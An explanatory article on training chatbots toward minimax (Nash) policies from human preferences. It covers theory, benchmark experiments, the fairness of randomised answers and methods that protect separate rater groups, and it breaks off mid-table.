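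A dataset that covers a minimax policy isn't enough to ensure that the developer learns one. Huang and colleagues construct two populations that differ only in their preferences, and a dataset that covers a minimax policy for each. However many comparisons the developer collects in this way, in at least one of the populations some rival policy will on average win at least 53% of comparisons against the learned policy.

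Suppose the data contain only responses a and b, and raters split evenly between them. Nobody has compared either with a third response, c. In one population, 70% prefer a to c and everyone prefers c to b, so always giving a is minimax. In another, a and b swap roles, so always giving b is minimax. Both populations would produce the same data. If the developer always gives a but the second population is the real one, everyone would prefer c. The best hedge is to give c three sevenths of the time and a and b two sevenths each, but even that can lose to a single response by 59% to 41%.

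The difficulty is that a minimax policy must not lose to any other policy, so it has to be compared with all of them. Reward training, by contrast, is guaranteed only to match policies that the data cover.

It is enough, though, for the developer to compare each response that the minimax policy gives with every alternative, a condition known as *unilateral coverage*. If one of 1,000 responses is a Condorcet winner, comparing it with the others takes 999 pairs, while comparing all the responses with each other would take 499,500.

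But the developer doesn't know in advance which 999 pairs these are. Chen and Zhang make this objection in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026), arguing that checking whether the data are sufficient requires already knowing the equilibrium. They instead use a condition tied to the reference policy, which the developer knows.

Huang and colleagues weaken the requirement in another way. Their chi-squared penalty requires only that, for each strong rival, the data cover one that is nearly as strong. This condition is much easier to meet if the developer is content not to lose to rivals reasonably close to the reference policy. A rare response that would beat the policy could still go unnoticed.

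The KL penalty makes learning from a fixed dataset faster. Zhang, Chen and Jiang prove that, given unilateral coverage, the shortfall from equilibrium shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the data cuts it to a quarter. In earlier results it shrank only with the square root of that number, so the same increase would halve it. But the new bound grows with the cube of 1/τ when the penalty is weak, and it applies to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

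Developers can also keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses during training, so that raters see the responses whose scores might be wrong. Huang and colleagues note that this reduces overoptimisation but consider it costly and often impractical.

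## What have experiments with trained language models shown?

In one small, artificial experiment, a language model learned the policies that the theory predicts. In larger experiments, methods that seek the minimax policy have raised chatbots' benchmark scores. But the benchmarks don't test whether a rival could beat the trained policy, or whom that policy serves.

### A test with three colours

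Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran the small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a Google model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The prompt asked for a favourite colour from red, blue and green, and ended just before the answer. A second prompt, for a test with only two options, left out green. For each test, they simulated 2,048 comparisons. Each time, they drew two colours and one member of an imaginary population, and recorded which colour that person ranked higher.

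One copy of the model learned from a reward model through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Another learned through SPO, a self-play method that Swamy and co-authors proposed in 2024. SPO samples several responses from the current policy and rewards each one according to the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. Neither training run used a KL penalty.

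| Simulated population | Reward model with PPO | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| The five raters of the colour example | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same five, choosing only between red and blue | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle | One colour always (green in the reported run) | Each colour about a third of the time |

In the first two tests, adding green changed the PPO policy's answer from blue to red but did not change the self-play policy's answer. In the third, the ideal scores are equal, so chance variation in sampling and training determined which colour PPO chose.

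The majority results are better evidence than the cycle result. Maura-Rivero and colleagues gave the self-play run, but not the PPO run, an *entropy bonus*, which is an extra reward for spreading probability over several responses, to keep it exploring. In the majority tests the bonus worked against the predicted answer, and the policy still settled on blue. In the cycle the bonus favoured the predicted answer, because equal thirds is both the minimax policy and the most even policy. With the same bonus, PPO might also have produced all three colours, since their fitted scores were probably close.

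An uneven cycle would distinguish the two explanations. With groups of 45%, 30% and 25%, for example, the minimax policy's probabilities would be 50%, 10% and 40%, which an entropy bonus alone wouldn't produce.

### What three one-word answers leave out

The experiment shows that an ordinary training algorithm can find the minimax policy when the preferences are known and there are few possible responses. Several features of the experiment made this easier than it would be for a chatbot.

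The self-play run looked up the share of simulated people who preferred one colour to another instead of using a trained preference model, so it avoided the errors that such a model makes on unfamiliar responses. Any word that wasn't one of the colours automatically lost to one that was. A tenth of each training batch consisted of the three colours in equal proportions, so the policy kept learning about a colour even if it had almost stopped producing it. A developer can't do this for an open-ended question, because nobody can list all the possible answers.

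A chatbot's policy is also harder to measure. Researchers can read the probability of "blue" directly from the model, but the probability of arguing for one side of a referendum is spread over an enormous number of essays, so they have to estimate it by sampling responses and sorting them by position. Finally, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained and tested each policy on a single prompt, while a chatbot has to apply what it learned to prompts that no rater saw.

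### Benchmark results

Larger experiments began with summarisation. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, one model beat its RLHF counterpart in 59.8% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2, a Google language model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites this figure.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues tested their method, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), on general chat. They reported results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, researchers usually report a *length-controlled* win rate, which uses a statistical model to remove the effect of length. On this measure, SPPO scored 28.5% against GPT-4 Turbo when starting from Mistral 7B and 38.8% when starting from Llama 3 8B.

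Wu, Huang and colleagues proposed a method called MNPO in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025), later published at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026. In its main version, each new policy competes against a weighted mixture of its own earlier versions, which they expected to reduce the instability that comes from training against one opponent at a time. They trained Gemma 2 9B for three rounds, using preferences from the reward model ArmoRM and GPT-5-mini as the judge. Arena-Hard measures win rates on difficult prompts, and MT-Bench gives a score out of ten.

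| Training method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SimPO | 55.2% | 45.0% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

DPO and SimPO assume that each response has a single score, while SPPO, INPO and MNPO seek a minimax policy. MNPO came first on every benchmark, leading INPO by 4.2 points on Arena-Hard but only 1.2 points on AlpacaEval. For comparison, *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard error of up to 1.9 points for uncorrected win rates on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts. SPPO did slightly worse on Arena-Hard than the model it started from.

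Benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. Before any of this training, Gemma 2 9B outscored the much larger Llama 3.3 70B by 50% to 29% on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 14 points on Arena-Hard.

### Preferences that could not form a cycle

The MNPO results provide little evidence about cyclic preferences, the case that motivates a mixed policy. The preferences came from a reward model's scores, so they couldn't form a cycle. Without a KL penalty, the ideal minimax and reward-maximising policies would therefore be the same. Any advantage for MNPO in this experiment must come from how it trains or how it handles the penalty.

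Wu and colleagues describe a second version as suited to disagreement among annotators. They trained three competing policies, each with a different reward model, and the policies scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval. The reward models stood in for annotators with different standards, but GPT-5-mini judged all the results, so the scores don't show whether any policy was a good compromise between the three standards. The usual proofs don't apply to this version either, because the reward models can rank the policies differently.

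In 2024, Tsai and colleagues tested Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), whose practical version also starts from scores. In each round, the current policy generated five responses to a prompt and GPT-4o generated a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6, and the policy trained on pairs whose ratings differed enough. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary DPO. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test cyclic preferences.

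They also acknowledge how much GPT-4o contributed to the gains. It rated the responses, supplied some of them, served as an opponent and judged the benchmark. In a separate set of runs, leaving out its responses lowered the length-controlled score from 43.9% to 37.0%. That drop is more than half of the gain over the starting model, although the uncorrected win rate fell by less than a percentage point. Some of the improvement could therefore come from learning to write like the judge. Mistral's answers also grew to more than five times their original length.

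### Replacing the reward model

A more direct test keeps the training method but replaces the reward model with one that can represent cyclic preferences. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, using a preference model that describes each response by several numbers instead of one.

They first built four datasets in which the preferred response depended on a different quality in each comparison, so the preferences formed a cycle. On held-out pairs, their model predicted every preference correctly, while a reward model was right 50% to 63% of the time. When three responses form a cycle, any ranking gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so no reward model could score above 67%. They compare the reward model's performance to random guessing rather than to this limit.

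RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses. When both models started from a 2-billion-parameter language model, the new model scored 82.3% and the reward model scored 74.9%. With an 8-billion-parameter language model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. The extra flexibility therefore helped on ordinary preferences too, but much less with the larger model.

The results were less clear when Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B policies with each kind of preference model. They used SPPO and their own variant of it, which maximises the log odds of winning. Policies trained with the new preference model had higher uncorrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo in every comparison, but after correction for length their win rates were lower in all eight comparisons from the second and third rounds. In one third-round comparison, the policy trained with the new model had an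 uncorrected win rate of 45.6%, compared with 42.1% for the other policy, but a corrected rate of 36.1%, compared with 40.0%.

It is unclear whether the more flexible model led to better answers or mainly to longer ones. The length correction is an estimate, and a longer answer can be better. But these results don't show that representing cycles improves a chatbot, and nobody knows how many of the benchmark's prompts would produce a cycle among people.

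### The average policy and the last checkpoint

The theoretical guarantees for MNPO, Zhang and colleagues' variant and the idealised form of DNO apply to the average of the policies from all rounds. To use that average, a developer would have to keep every round's model and pick one at random for each response. Developers usually deploy a single saved model, or *checkpoint*, instead, often the last.

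The difference matters when preferences form a cycle. In the equal-thirds example, suppose training begins with a policy that always gives y1, and each round switches to the response that beats the previous one. The policy then gives y3 in the second round and y2 in the third. The average of the three rounds gives each response a third of the time, and no other policy beats it. But the third policy always gives y2, and two thirds of raters prefer y1 to y2.

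Smaller steps don't solve the problem. Most of these methods approximate an update in which the new policy is

π_new(y) ∝ π(y) · e^(η·w(y)),

where w(y) is the win rate of y against the current policy π, and η is the size of the step. Suppose the minimax policy π\* gives every available response some of the time, as in the equal-thirds cycle. After one update, the distance KL(π\*, π) has changed by

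log(Σ π(y)·e^(η·w(y))) − η · Σ π\*(y)·w(y).

The second sum is the win rate of π\* against π, which is one half because every response ties with π\*. The first term is at least η/2, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never less than the average of the exponents, and π wins half of its comparisons against itself. The distance therefore never shrinks, and unless training starts at the minimax policy, each round moves the current policy further from it, even as the average policy approaches it.

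The average also needs many rounds to have a strong guarantee. If the policy starts from equal probabilities and uses the best step size, the standard bound for three responses requires about 220 rounds to guarantee a win rate of 45% against every rival. MNPO and DNO both used three rounds, for which the same bound guarantees only 7%. These are worst cases, and the actual policies may do much better, but the proofs give no real assurance about them.

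A KL penalty can make the last checkpoint converge too. Munos and colleagues proved this for their method, but their proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each response separately, which isn't true of a neural network. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* attributes such convergence to careful, conservative updates. With the penalty, the policy also converges to a different target, the penalised equilibrium, where the probability of a minority's preferred response depends heavily on the reference policy.

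Practical methods depart from the theory in other ways. Tsai and colleagues note that the version of DNO they tested has none of the idealised version's guarantees, because it relies on a limited number of samples, replaces win rates with ratings, discards close comparisons and keeps one checkpoint. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, identify exploration as a central obstacle for simple iterative methods. A policy that trains on its own responses may rarely produce the response that would beat it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues avoided this by adding colours to each batch. Nan and colleagues instead make the policy explore adversarially, and report that this outperformed the methods they compared it with on Llama 3 8B.

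### What the benchmarks did not measure

AlpacaEval tests a policy against one fixed opponent, so a high score can't confirm that no rival beats the policy, though a low score can suggest that one does. SPPO scored 38.8% against GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests that a better policy existed, at least according to AlpacaEval's judge. Defenders can reply that the target covers only policies that a small model could learn. Researchers could test this by training a second copy of the model to beat the finished one and reporting how often it wins. None of the benchmark results above includes such a test.

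The way researchers generate answers for a benchmark can also remove the randomness they mean to study. Tsai and colleagues set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks each word, to 0.001, so the model almost always picks its most probable next word. A policy that should give three one-word answers 50%, 10% and 40% of the time would almost always give the first. In the cycle with groups of 45%, 30% and 25%, a rival that always gave the third answer would win 55% of comparisons against the first.

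The results also leave out what matters most to critics of the target:

- **Satisfaction by rater group.** None of the benchmark results breaks down judgements by group. A language model did the judging each time, and Tsai and colleagues note that they had no human study. Group results do exist for methods built around groups, such as MaxMin-RLHF.
- **Variety on contested prompts.** The main results for MNPO and for Zhang and colleagues' method contain no measure of it. Tsai and colleagues say they didn't measure the diversity of their policy's samples.
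- **The probabilities of rival responses.** Of the experiments described here, only the one with colours reports them.

Researchers could measure all three with existing models. They could choose a few hundred contested prompts, ask people from different groups to compare the main positions on each, and calculate the probability that the minimax policy would give each position, with and without the KL penalty. They could then sample 1,000 responses per prompt at the temperature that users get and sort them by position to estimate the model's actual probabilities to within about three percentage points. The same people could rate the sampled responses. If the estimates matched the calculated probabilities, the training would have reached its target, and the ratings would show which groups were satisfied with it.

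## Is it acceptable to draw a chatbot's response by lot?

Even if a trained model matched the minimax probabilities exactly, each user would get only one response to their question. In the equal-thirds cycle, every user has the same chance of each response before the draw. Afterwards, one user has their favourite and another has their last choice, and both may be unaware that the model could have answered differently. A lottery can be fair before the draw, which philosophers call *ex ante* fairness, without being fair after it, which they call *ex post* fairness.

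### When is a lottery fair?

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness is based on *claims*, which are reasons to give someone a good because we owe it to them in particular. As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, the core principle is to treat equal claims equally. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a drug and there is only one dose. A lottery gives them equal chances, but only one of them gets the drug, so the theory ranks it second best. The perfectly fair option is to give the drug to neither, which would usually be a terrible waste. Broome therefore adds a separate requirement that claims be satisfied, which can outweigh fairness.

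Other philosophers question the theory's starting point. In *On Fairness and Claims*, Tomlin (2012) doubts that claims are the right focus, partly because fairness could then not help decide who should have which claims. That question is open for chatbots, since raters, users and people affected by what users do might all have claims. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood raised the problem of measuring how strong claims are. Sharadin replies that this does not undermine Broome's account of what fairness requires, but a developer who wanted to set the odds by strength of claim would still have to measure it.

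Broome's theory explains an objection that Peter Diamond made to standard utility theory in 1967. Under standard utility theory, if two outcomes are equally good, any lottery between them is exactly as good as either. Diamond thought that a lottery could be better because it is fair.

The same objection applies to the minimax target. A policy's win rate is an average over its responses, so randomness has no value of its own. If raters split evenly between y and z, then always giving y, always giving z and choosing between them by coin toss are all minimax. When raters' preferences form a cycle, the policy mixes responses only because any single response would lose to another. Fairness to raters isn't part of the calculation.

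The minimax policy's odds can therefore be unfair by Broome's standard. When three groups with 45%, 30% and 25% of people have preferences that form a cycle, their members get their favourite response 50%, 10% and 40% of the time. If everyone has an equal claim to their favourite, fairness would require giving each response a one-third chance. With two responses and a 60/40 split, it would require a coin toss, but the minimax policy always picks the majority's favourite. Under Broome's theory, that choice can still be justified because it satisfies more claims, but it would remain unfair.

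### A response is not a scarce good

Two patients need a lottery because there is only one dose. A chatbot can give y1 to one user and y2 to another, so it would not need a lottery if it had information about what each user wanted. It needs one only because it lacks that information, or because its developer doesn't want it to tailor answers to each user's views. Halpern and colleagues note the worry that such tailoring could narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe.

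When the three groups are equally large, every policy gives a random user their favourite a third of the time, but a lottery changes which users get theirs. Suppose the same groups form a cycle on 100 prompts. A fixed policy that always picks the first group's favourite gives that group its favourite 100 times and the second group its last choice 100 times. If the policy instead draws independently for each prompt, nearly every user gets their favourite between 24 and 43 times. Repeated draws reduce the unfairness that remains after any single draw.

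People may also care what a chatbot tells everyone else. If a million users ask the same question, each of the three responses will reach a third of them, give or take about a thousand. For someone who wants their view to be heard, this is more like dividing a good than holding a lottery for it.

### What voting theorists say about chance

A perfect cycle provides the clearest argument for a randomised voting rule. If we rename y1 as y2, y2 as y3 and y3 as y1, the same three rankings remain, but a different group holds each one. A rule that treats voters alike and options alike must therefore give all three options the same probability. Any rule that picks one winner must favour some voter or option.

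Randomness also helps avoid penalising people for voting. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four options and enough voters, any rule that picks a single winner without randomness, and always picks a Condorcet winner when one exists, will sometimes give a voter a worse result than if they had stayed at home. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list *participation*, the absence of this problem, among the virtues of maximal lotteries. Suppose the rule returns lottery p if one voter stays at home and lottery q if they vote. Without that voter, p does not lose to q, and with them, q does not lose to p. Their vote is the only difference, so they cannot prefer p, meaning they cannot be more likely to prefer p's outcome to q's than the reverse.

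However, chance does not by itself remove the incentive to lie. Allan Gibbard showed in 1977 that, with three or more options, random dictatorship is essentially the only rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting and no option wins if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. Maximal lotteries give up the protection against misreporting in order to respect majorities.

The practical case against lotteries in elections is that a single draw settles the result for everybody, perhaps for years, and the losers have to trust that it was honest. A chatbot makes many small draws, so any one bad result matters less. But it is harder to check that the draws are honest, because each user sees only a few of them.

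### Chatbots already give different answers

Defenders of the minimax target can reply that language models sample their words at random anyway. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) measured how much answers vary in *Ask Again*. In July 2026 they sent 200 prompts that call for a list to the public web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, each 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Two answers to the same request named a different first item 32% of the time. Answers varied more for subjective prompts than for objective ones.

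Users would struggle to learn the odds by repeating a question. When the two items a chatbot most often listed first were within ten percentage points of each other, asking 25 times identified the more common one only about 60% of the time. Switching to another company's chatbot changed the answer more than repeating the question did. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini always listed Kambala first, while Perplexity never listed it.

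Answers to moral questions can be more uniform. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports a study in which 19 model configurations answered questions about healthcare decisions ten times under each condition, with five or seven possible answers to each question. Depending on the question, the median configuration gave its most common answer 63% to 84% of the time.

Users already face some randomness in chatbots' responses, but that doesn't justify a minimax lottery, because nobody chose the existing odds to reflect disagreement among people. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could not tell how much of the variation came from the model and how much from web searches or the companies' experiments.

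### Taste, values and facts

A lottery is easiest to defend in matters of taste. Someone who asks for a dinner idea or the opening of a story loses little from an unlucky draw and can ask again. In the equal-thirds cycle, three tries include the user's favourite 70% of the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that sampling from a mixture of policies can be especially valuable in creative work, where trained models tend to repeat a few high-scoring responses.

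The argument from competing claims fails for factual questions with a known answer. Everyone who asks has a claim to the correct answer, and one response can satisfy all those claims. Holding a mistaken belief doesn't give anyone a claim to hear it repeated. In a 2023 example, ChatGPT sometimes named Japan and sometimes Hong Kong as the country with the highest life expectancy. Choosing between those answers by lot would misinform some users without being fairer to anyone.

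Removing the randomness would not make a popular answer true. If 60% of raters wrongly prefer a dangerous dose to a safe one, the minimax policy always recommends the dangerous dose. A policy that drew answers in proportion to their support would at least recommend the safe dose 40% of the time. The developer's mistake is letting a vote decide a factual question, whether or not the answer is then drawn by lot.

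Inconsistent safety advice can be a problem even when every answer is reasonable. A chatbot might tell a user in one session to change a password every month and in another to change it only after a breach. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that a model can give good advice that is inconsistent from one run to the next. It warns that conflicting guidance may confuse people and lead them to behave less securely, but it bases this concern on earlier work and did not measure whether the models' answers had this effect.

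Contested moral and political questions are harder. If two equal camps disagree about a referendum, each user has some claim to a response that takes their side seriously, but a one-sided essay can't argue for both. Declining to answer is like giving the drug to neither patient, and both camps might prefer it to a coin toss. Piller describes children who would rather have no family outing than see a sibling win the draw for where to go.

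Pairwise comparisons can't reveal whether raters would rather have a neutral response for certain or an even chance of an essay for each side, because raters only compare one response with another. Suppose each camp ranks an essay for its own side first, a neutral response second and an essay for the other side last. Every comparison is then a tie, so the minimax target permits any policy.

### How people react to inconsistent advice

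Most of the experiments predate 2025 and used models that companies have since replaced. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022 whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers then showed each of 1,851 Americans one of six answers and asked for their own judgement of a trolley dilemma.

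Participants' judgments moved towards whichever side the advice they read had taken. When the dilemma involved pushing a stranger off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority's verdict. But 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without it. Telling them that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference to its influence. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who correctly recalled both the advice and its source, so the effect on less attentive readers may be smaller.

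Ikeda (2024) followed this up in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, with two studies totalling 1,925 participants. ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did, though some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions, were less susceptible.

These results make a lottery on moral questions look worrying, because a person's view may depend on a draw they never knew about. But a chatbot that always gives the same advice also influences people, and it pushes them all in the same direction. Suppose a million users are evenly divided, and one in ten of those who read an essay against their view changes sides. If the chatbot always argues for one side, 50,000 people move to that side and the split becomes 55/45. If it tosses a coin for each user to choose which side to argue, 50,000 people still change their minds,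 but about 25,000 move each way and the split stays even. The lottery preserves the overall balance of opinion, though individuals can still be swayed by chance.

Other studies showed people the inconsistency directly. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 participants one, two or three passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Participants who saw contradictory passages thought less of the AI but understood the information better, and this benefit was greatest with two passages.

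Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, report a study from a 2024 workshop. Each of the 19 participants, almost all students, saw one answer from GPT-4 to a question and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. The questionnaires showed no significant effect on trust. In interviews, contradictory answers to a logic puzzle made some people doubt the model, while people who had asked for advice on work-life balance were more open to disagreement. That fits the distinction between facts and matters of judgement, but only four people were in the advice group.

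More recent work also suggests that visible inconsistency lowers trust. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants' average confidence in their own answers fell from 5.24 to 4.68 when the language model they used was inconsistent, and their rating of its justifications fell from 5.42 to 4.20. Their accuracy did not reliably change. University students interviewed for *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) also linked consistency with trust, but one who complained that ChatGPT was sometimes right and sometimes wrong was objecting to errors more than to variety.

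A user who receives a single response sees no inconsistency and has no reason to trust it less. This is a weak defence of the lottery, because it means the lottery is least likely to bother people when they don't know about it.

### The guarantee disappears if the system stops drawing

A minimax policy that mixes responses keeps its guarantee only if the deployed system draws at random. In the equal-thirds cycle, a system that always returns y1 loses to a rival that always returns y3, because two thirds of raters prefer y3 to y1. Three ordinary engineering choices can make a system always return the same response without changing the trained model.

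The first is a low sampling temperature. At temperature T, the system raises the probability of each possible next word to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The table shows the effect on one-word answers in the cycle with groups of 45%, 30% and 25%.

| Temperature | y1 | y2 | y3 | Win rate against a rival that always gives y3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
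| 0.5 | 60% | 2% | 38% | 47.6% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 0.02% | 25% | 46.2% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 45% |

Exactly equal probabilities would stay equal at any temperature above zero, but training never makes them exactly equal. If a model gives three answers 34%, 33% and 33% of the time, a temperature of 0.01 raises the first answer's share to about 91%.

With longer responses, the result also depends on wording, because temperature acts on one word at a time. Suppose three positions are equally likely, but essays for the third can begin with either of two words, while essays for each of the others have only one possible first word. At a temperature near zero, the system never begins an essay for the third position.

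Developers have good reason to lower the temperature, since unlikely words are often mistakes. If a system can list the main positions, it could draw one of them using the unadjusted probabilities and then write the response at a low temperature.

Caching is another way to lose the draw. If a system stores its first response to a prompt and returns it to everyone who later sends the same prompt, one draw serves all of them. Each user still had an equal chance of each response before that draw, but the spread across users is gone. A rival that had to commit beforehand would still win only half the time on average. One that could see the stored response would win two thirds. (Many systems store only the intermediate calculations for a prompt, which leaves the choice of response random.)

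In *best-of-n* selection, the system draws n responses and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. If y1 scores even slightly higher than the other responses, the system returns it whenever it is among the n draws. When each of the three responses has a one-third chance of being drawn and n = 10, the system returns y1 98% of the time, and a rival that always gives y3 wins about 66% of comparisons.

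### Consistency without a single answer

Defenders of the lottery argue that any fixed choice within a cycle of preferences is arbitrary. In the colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, the reward-trained model always answered green, although nothing in the preferences favoured it. Critics can accept this and still prefer a fixed answer because it is predictable and the same for everyone who asks.

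A developer can provide some of that predictability and still vary responses across users by having the system make one draw per user and remember it. A user who repeats a question then gets the same response each time. The guarantee holds on average across users, but someone whose draw was their last choice can no longer get a better response by asking again.

The system could also say that it might have answered differently, or show several responses together. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should decline moral questions or give arguments on both sides, and that users should learn to ask for the opposing case. They found that people follow advice even when they know it comes from a chatbot, so a general warning probably has little effect. They did not test a more specific warning that the same chatbot had also argued for the opposite conclusion.

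## What would it take to protect each rater group separately?

Pooled preferences don't show whether the same people lose on every prompt. A developer who wants to prevent that has to keep each group's preferences separate during training and then choose how to balance them. One approach raises the reward of whichever group is worst off. Another, closer to the minimax policy, maximises the win rate that a single policy can guarantee to every group.

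### A reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with how pooling preferences affects a small group. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group in which 90% prefer y to z, and the other 20% belong to a group in which only 10% do. Overall, 74% of raters prefer y, which is 16 points from the large group's figure and 64 points from the small group's. The paper proves more generally that a single reward model's error for a group has a lower limit, which rises as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more unusual.

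Their method has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a number of groups and sets up one reward model for each.
2. Each rater goes into the group whose reward model makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
3. The developer refits each reward model to the comparisons of the raters now in its group. Assigning and refitting alternate until the groups settle, a standard statistical procedure called *expectation-maximisation*, or EM.
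4. The developer trains the policy in rounds. Each round finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and takes a PPO step that raises that group's reward.

Written out, the target is

max over π, min over groups g, of (average of r_g(y) over responses from π) − τ·KL(π, μ),

where r_g is the reward model for group g. Chakraborty and colleagues take the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off person fares.

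### What the tests showed

The first test used GPT-2, a small and old language model, to continue film reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model led to positive but wordy reviews, while the max-min policy wrote positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about tone, so one review could satisfy both groups.

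The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating raters with different preferences. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted their choices with 67% and 70% accuracy. When one group was twice as large as the other, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%. When it was ten times as large, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

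Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies for three pairs of groups. The table gives each policy's win rate against the original Tulu2-7B, as judged for each group. In the last row, group A is the larger group.

| Training | First pair, A / B | Second pair, A / B | Third pair, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
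| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about seven points, so most of the individual differences mean little. The pattern for group B is more convincing. At a ratio of ten to one, ordinary training left the group worse off than no training in all three pairs, while max-min training did so in none.

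The policies with the best results for group B were no worse for group A here, which suggests that the two groups' tastes were fairly compatible, or that the original model was easy to improve on for both. GPT-4 both simulated the raters and judged the results. The clustering put every user in the right group after four rounds, but there were only two groups, equal in size, and the method was given the number of groups in advance. Finding a group that makes up a tenth of the raters would be harder.

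### Comparing one group's reward with another's

The max-min target requires comparing rewards between groups, but raters' choices between responses don't put those rewards on a common scale. Suppose the current policy has an average score of 1 in group 1's model and 0 in group 2's. Adding 2 to all of group 2's scores changes no predicted vote, but it makes group 1 count as worst off instead of group 2. The developer has to fix a common zero, for example by setting the reference policy's average score to zero for each group.

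The spread of each group's scores also affects the policy. Suppose group 1 scores A at 2 and B at 0, while group 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy gives A only a third of the time, because at that rate both groups average 2/3. In a Bradley-Terry model, a wider gap between scores means that a group's members vote more consistently, so a group whose members agree more can get its favourite less often.

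### Telling the model which group is asking

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) adapt DPO to optimise for the worst-off group. Each group's weight grows with the policy's accumulated error on that group's comparisons, and training concentrates on the groups with the most weight.

One test of training with group weights used Gemma 2B and survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the preferred response was the most common answer there, and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. Averaged over five runs, training with the weights reduced the error for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries, compared with the same training without them.

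This experiment addresses a different problem from the one that critics of the minimax policy raise. The prompt names the group, so the model can give one answer for Nigeria and another for Japan, and the groups don't compete for a single response. The weights correct uneven learning, which occurs when one group has less data or its preferences are harder to predict. Ramesh and colleagues say that the method has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally difficult to learn. Within each country, the method did not protect people who gave a less common answer.

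### The best guarantee for everyone

A *Blackwell winner* avoids the problem of comparing rewards by using win rates, which have the same meaning for every group. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues named it in *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) after David Blackwell, who in 1956 studied games with several payoffs at once. Their criteria were qualities such as comfort and speed, but the mathematics is the same if each criterion is one group's preferences.

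Against any rival, a policy has a list of win rates, one for each criterion. The developer specifies a *target set* of acceptable lists, such as all those in which every win rate is at least 40%. The Blackwell winner is the policy whose list stays closest to that set against the worst possible rival. With a single criterion and a threshold of one half, it is the minimax policy. If the threshold is the same for every criterion, at least one half, and distance means the largest shortfall, the Blackwell winner solves

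max over π, min over criteria k, min over π′, of P_k(π beats π′),

where P_k is the win rate on criterion k.

Suppose there are two groups and two responses. Everyone in the first group prefers A, everyone in the second prefers B, and the policy gives A with probability p. With the first group, the policy does worst against a rival that always gives A. It ties when it also gives A and loses otherwise, so the first group's guaranteed win rate is p/2, counting a tie as half a win. By the same reasoning, the second group's is (1 − p)/2.

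| Policy | Guarantee for the A group | Guarantee for the B group |
|---|---|---|
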